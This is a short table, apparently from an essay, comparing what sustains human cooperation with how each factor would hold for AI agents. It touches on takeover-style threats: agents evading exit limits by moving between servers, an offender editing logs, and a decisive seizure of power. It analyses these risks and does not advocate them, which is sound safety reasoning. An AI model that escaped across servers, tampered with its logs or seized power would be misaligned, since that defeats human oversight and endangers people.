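| Internalised norms | Upbringing, anger at cheats and reluctance to break promises | Training can produce the behaviour, but tests may not show whether it will last |
| Mutual dependence | Specialised skills and distant markets | Holds for some physical resources, weaker for agents that can copy skills |
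| Limited exit | Land, family and reputation tie people to a place | Holds for grids, fails for agents that can move between servers |
| An authority in the background | Courts, police or experimenters, though foragers had none | Absent by assumption |
| Reliable memory | Gossip and personal recollection | Potentially better, if the offender cannot edit the logs |
| Patience | Long lives and concern for descendants | Potentially better, but dangerous if a seizure could be decisive |
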